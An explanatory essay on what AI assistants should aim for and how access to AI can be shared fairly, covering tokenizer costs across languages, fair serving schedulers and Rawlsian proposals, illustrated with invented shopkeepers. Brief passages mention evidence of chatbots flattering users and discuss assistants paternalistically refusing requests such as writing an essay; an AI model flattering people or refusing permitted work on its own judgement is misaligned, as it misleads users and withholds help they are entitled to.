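OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An Updated Model Spec for More Capable and Beneficial AI* (2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

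Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should consider what a user wants now, the deeper aims behind her request, and the unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. Claude should respect her right to make her own decisions, support her ability to act on them, and care about her long-term well-being. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

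Both companies thus combine several of Gabriel's targets. OpenAI gives instructions a special role as evidence of what people value, and Anthropic's test for reliance is close to informed preference. Neither document gives fixed weights for agency and well-being, so the model has to use judgement when they conflict. The documents state what the companies want and are not evidence of how their models behave.

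### The case for satisfaction

People usually know more about their own aims than an assistant does, and an assistant that ignores this knowledge may give help that suits nobody. Suppose a woman wants to get to a clinic, but the only goal she can currently attain is a different one. A robot has time either to clear the path to the clinic or to open a door to seven other places. Clearing the path would give her two attainable goals, or 1 bit of power, and opening the door would give her eight, or 3 bits. A robot that maximised her power would open the door, and she would still be unable to reach the clinic.

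Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. If she can tell the robot where she wants to go before it acts, and it follows requests, all nine goals are within her reach, so obedience scores well on the measure. This works for a chatbot that waits for a request, but not for decisions developers make in advance, such as which languages or medical topics to cover, because somebody then has to judge which goals people are likely to have.

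They also suggest a compromise, in which the system learns about a person's actual goals and weights each possible goal by how likely she is to have it. If she almost certainly wants the clinic, the robot clears the path. But if all the weight falls on one goal, her power depends only on her chance of attaining it, and the system no longer counts it as a loss if she gives up on everything else. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give goals that a person shows no sign of having.

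A defender of satisfaction can also accept the evidence on flattery and skills and still aim to satisfy users. The students might have rated the chatbot differently after the exam, and the people in Cheng's experiment might regret a lost friendship. Developers could collect ratings weeks later, or ask users who know the effects of the help whether they would want the same kind again. Later ratings would reflect harms that people eventually notice, but not harms that they never discover or that change what they want.

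The strongest argument for following users' wishes is that it lets them decide what is good for them. An assistant that refuses to write a student's essay so that she will learn puts its developer's idea of her good before her own. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing, but warn that this can become paternalism if a company builds in its own values without saying so. They would let people choose between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that holds them to longer-term goals they have set for themselves. The student could then have the assistant tutor her during term and write her job applications for her. Even with this choice, someone who has learned to expect little may pick the assistant that demands the least of her.

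## Sharing access to AI among many people, 2022–2026

Some AI systems have more users than their computers can serve at once, so the provider has to decide how much help each person gets. It could give everyone the same number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Tokens, which most companies charge for, are a resource in Dworkin's sense. The provider could instead try to let everyone get the same amount done, which is closer to equal capability, or try to make everyone equally satisfied.

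### Equal tokens and unequal results

Suppose a town buys 180,000 tokens a month for three shopkeepers. Each uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, to place orders with suppliers. Grace writes in English and gives clear instructions. Hirut writes in a language that needs three times as many tokens as English for the same text. Leo writes in English but gives vague instructions, so half of his orders go wrong, and he rarely notices. The figures are invented.

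| User | Tokens per correct order | Correct orders with 60,000 tokens each | Satisfaction (0–10) | Tokens needed for 30 correct orders each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grace | 1,000 | 60 | 5 | 30,000 |
| Hirut | 3,000 | 20 | 7 | 90,000 |
| Leo | 2,000 | 30 | 9 | 60,000 |

The three people have equal resources, at 60,000 tokens each. Hirut is worst off in what she can get done, while Grace, who expects the most, is worst off in satisfaction. Giving everyone enough tokens for 30 correct orders would mean taking away half of Grace's tokens, and would lower the total from 110 correct orders to 90.

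Without taking anything from Grace, the town could also improve the rate at which tokens turn into orders, a conversion factor in Sen's sense. If a better system halved the number of tokens Hirut's language needs, she could place 40 orders with her 60,000 tokens. If a short course taught Leo to give clear instructions, he could place 60 orders.

### Measured gaps

Programs called tokenizers cut text into tokens. Developers build most tokenizers largely from English text, so these programs tend to cut other languages into more tokens. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) compared translations of 2,009 sentences. They found that with the tokenizer OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali 13.7 times. They estimated that a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o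 would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia.

There are similar gaps for other languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the same OpenAI tokenizer and found ratios of 6.8 for Amharic and 3.1 for Yorùbá. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but the token counts are easy to check. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found that even French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven tokenizers in current use.

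Tokenizer design can reduce the gap considerably. Khmer needs 14.3 times as many tokens as English with a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, but 2.4 times as many with one from Google. With the tokenizer that the Indian company Sarvam uses for its larger models, none of the Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues tested needs more than 2.5 times as many tokens as English.

The disadvantage can grow during a long task, because an agent often sends the whole history of its work back to the model at each step. Serval simulated a task that adds 5,000 tokens per step in English and 41% more in French. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once reaches its limit at step 26 in English and step 19 in French. Some companies also charge a higher rate for long inputs. Under one such price list, the French user starts paying the higher rate at step 29 and the English user at step 41. Between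 those steps, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

Extra tokens do not always make up for the difference between languages. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on the same tasks in 23 languages. All five succeeded less often, on average, in languages with little training data than in widely used ones. On one set of tasks, agents working in the less-supported languages used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) reports that seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, and that larger models from the same family did not close the gap. Extra training may do more to close it. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, a small amount helped openly available models more in less-supported languages than in English.

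The evidence on skill is less direct. *Learning Curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 after also adjusting for the model, purpose and country. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who get poor results may stop using it, so the difference does not prove that practice makes people better at using AI.

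People can be satisfied with an AI's help even when they lack the skill to use it well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, analysed 27,000 conversations and found that skilled users had more failures than novices but also did better on complex tasks. Skilled users' failures tended to be visible because they checked the answers and asked for changes. Novices more often had conversations that seemed to end well but missed what they needed, so, like Leo, they might give high ratings to help that had failed.

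### How servers divide their capacity

Many model servers process requests in the order they arrive, so one customer who sends thousands of requests can delay everyone else. Companies often limit how many requests each customer may send per minute, but this can leave computers idle when few people are using them.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed a scheduler that equalises the tokens served to each customer. It measures the service a customer has received as

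W = w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens.

Output tokens usually have a higher weight because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. Whenever there is room for another request, the scheduler picks one from the waiting customer with the lowest count. If one customer sends requests of 2,000 tokens and another sends requests of 200, the scheduler serves about ten of the second customer's requests for each of the first's.

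Customers who ask for less than an equal share get everything they ask for, and the others divide what is left. Nobody can save up an unused share, because when a customer returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises her count to at least the lowest count among those already waiting.

Sheng and colleagues proved that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout a period, the service they receive differs by at most

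2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M),

where L is the longest permitted input and M is the number of tokens the server can hold in memory at once. If output tokens have a weight of 2, M is 10,000, and inputs are short, the gap is at most 40,000 weighted tokens, whether the period lasts an hour or a month.

This is a strong guarantee of equal tokens, but a "customer" may be one person or a company with a million users. The scheduler would also leave Hirut with a third as many orders as Grace.

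Engineers have criticised token counts for other reasons. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, showed that customers with equal token totals can wait very different lengths of time and use different amounts of hardware. Their scheduler combines tokens, delay and hardware efficiency into one score, so its operator has to choose weights, much as Rawls had to for his index of primary goods.

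Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, instead compare how much sharing slows each agent down:

slowdown = (running time when sharing + waiting time) / running time alone.

They then adjust for how busy the server is, so that an agent counts as unfairly treated only if it does worse than it would under an equal division of the computers. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) applies a similar idea to single tokens, limiting how much later each may arrive than it would on an unshared machine.

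If an order takes one minute for Grace and three for Hirut when each has the system to herself, an equal slowdown of 2 means that Grace waits two minutes and Hirut waits six. Hirut gets three times as much computing per order, so she does better than under equal tokens, but she still waits three times as long because the measure counts the extra work her language requires as part of her task.

Commercial services also divide capacity by price. Lee and colleagues list options ranging from computers reserved for a single customer to discounted processing with no promise of speed. Sheng and colleagues allow for this by giving customers different weights, so that one with twice the weight of another gets twice the service when both are waiting.

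### Rawlsian proposals and the veil of ignorance

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argued that Rawls's principles apply to AI when it shapes a society's main institutions. In his view, such systems should be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

A year later, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants to test which principle people would choose for an AI assistant (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, 2023). In one game, players gathered wood from fields with many or few trees, and an assistant could either raise the group's total or help the worst-off players. People who did not know which field they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst off than those who did. They were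 also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference.

This is good evidence that people choose different rules when they do not know their own position. But the game measured everyone's success in the same way, so it does not show whether people would prefer to equalise tokens, results or satisfaction.

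In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, including Gabriel (2026), distinguish whether a person can use an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many she can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because one person can direct many at once, and because agents may compete with each other on their users' behalf. Unequal access could therefore widen existing gaps, though widely available agents could also narrow them, for example by helping people claim benefits or compare prices.

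Sharp and colleagues suggest *universal basic agency*, which treats access to AI agents as a primary good. Everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, though some people could still have better ones or more of them. This would help Hirut fill in a form, but it would help less if she were negotiating her rent, because the result might depend on how her agent compared with her landlord's, which could still be better.

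### An auction with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Dworkin's auction to sharing access to AI. Each user would get the same amount of a special currency, which her agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The result should pass the envy test if unspent currency counts as part of each user's bundle.

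The equal currency serves the same purpose as Dworkin's clamshells, but it equalizes less, because the auction covers a shared pool rather than everything people own, and the agents may be unequal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys, and that people without agents would need some other arrangement. Dworkin dealt with unequal talents through hypothetical insurance, which equal budgets do not replace. The auction would also need limits on exchanging ordinary money for the currency, since rich users could otherwise soon outbid the rest.

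The envy test can also miss Hirut's problem. If she and Grace each spend the same budget on 60,000 tokens, neither prefers the other's bundle, even though Grace can place three times as many orders. This gap counts as a difference in resources only if the evaluator includes how well the system handles each person's language among their resources.

### Public programmes and minimum floors

Some proposals would distribute computing power directly. In May 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Because people could sell their shares, this would be close to a cash grant.

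Governments have started with narrower programmes. In January 2024, the United States began a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power and other AI resources. Two months later, India approved a programme that includes subsidised AI chips for startups and researchers. Both mainly help people who build or study AI. Estonia's AI Leap, which began in September 2025, was designed to give about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI tools and to train their teachers. The training makes AI Leap more relevant to people like Leo, who already have access to AI but use it poorly.

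Programmes like these still need a standard for what counts as enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a general method for judging policies and technologies that starts with minimum floors for basic well-being, people's control over their own choices, protection of minorities from severe harm, and the environment. As with Nussbaum's thresholds, a high score in one dimension generally cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Once everyone is above the floors, an evaluator may add up gains and losses, using weights she states openly.

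Ruan's method is easy to apply to the three shopkeepers, although Ruan does not offer a scheme for sharing AI. Suppose each must be able to place at least 25 correct orders. This takes 25,000 tokens for Grace, 75,000 for Hirut and 50,000 for Leo, which leaves 30,000. If the town wants the most correct orders in total once everyone has reached this minimum, it gives the remaining tokens to Grace.

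| Rule | Grace | Hirut | Leo | Total orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal tokens | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Equal results | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Floor of 25, then largest total | 55 | 25 | 25 | 105 |
| Largest total | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

The town could also set a floor on response time, such as an answer within two minutes, and refuse to let extra orders make up for a longer wait. Floors protect Hirut without requiring full equality, but the town has to choose how high to set them. With only 120,000 tokens, it could not meet every floor, like a country too poor to meet all of Nussbaum's thresholds. Ruan lists strict floors, priority rules, vetoes and steep penalties as ways to apply the method, and these can give different answers when not every floor can be met.

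### The case against equal access

The last row of the table illustrates the efficiency objection. Equalizing results produces half as many orders as giving every token to Grace. Tomašev and colleagues call the welfare lost in this way the *price of fairness*. Counting orders probably exaggerates this loss, because Grace's 180th order is likely to matter less to her than Hirut's first does to Hirut.

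Sharing a server more fairly can reduce its output only slightly, and in some tests output rose. Lee and colleagues' scheduler reduced the worst slowdowns by an average of 44.4%, while processing between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work as the leading system they compared it with. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) also reports a fair scheduler that processed more work with shorter delays than the alternatives it was tested against. However, Sheng and colleagues proved that a server which never interrupts a request and always fills its memory cannot guarantee a gap smaller than w_out × M between two customers, so a stricter guarantee may leave some capacity unused.

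These results concern customers who already share a server. Extending access to a whole society could have much larger drawbacks. Sharp and colleagues warn that redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone, that caps on powerful agents could slow innovation, and that a single government-backed provider could weaken competition.

Another objection is that AI access may not be a primary good. Some people choose not to use agents for ethical or practical reasons, and most others can buy access with income, which is already on Rawls's list. A cash grant would let people who do not want an agent spend the money on something else, and would avoid the need to weigh AI access against the other goods in the index.

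This objection is convincing for an AI agent that plans holidays. It is weaker if courts, schools and benefit offices come to assume that everyone has an agent, because a person without one may then be unable to exercise her rights. A government could respond by giving everyone an agent or by ensuring that people can still deal with these offices without one.
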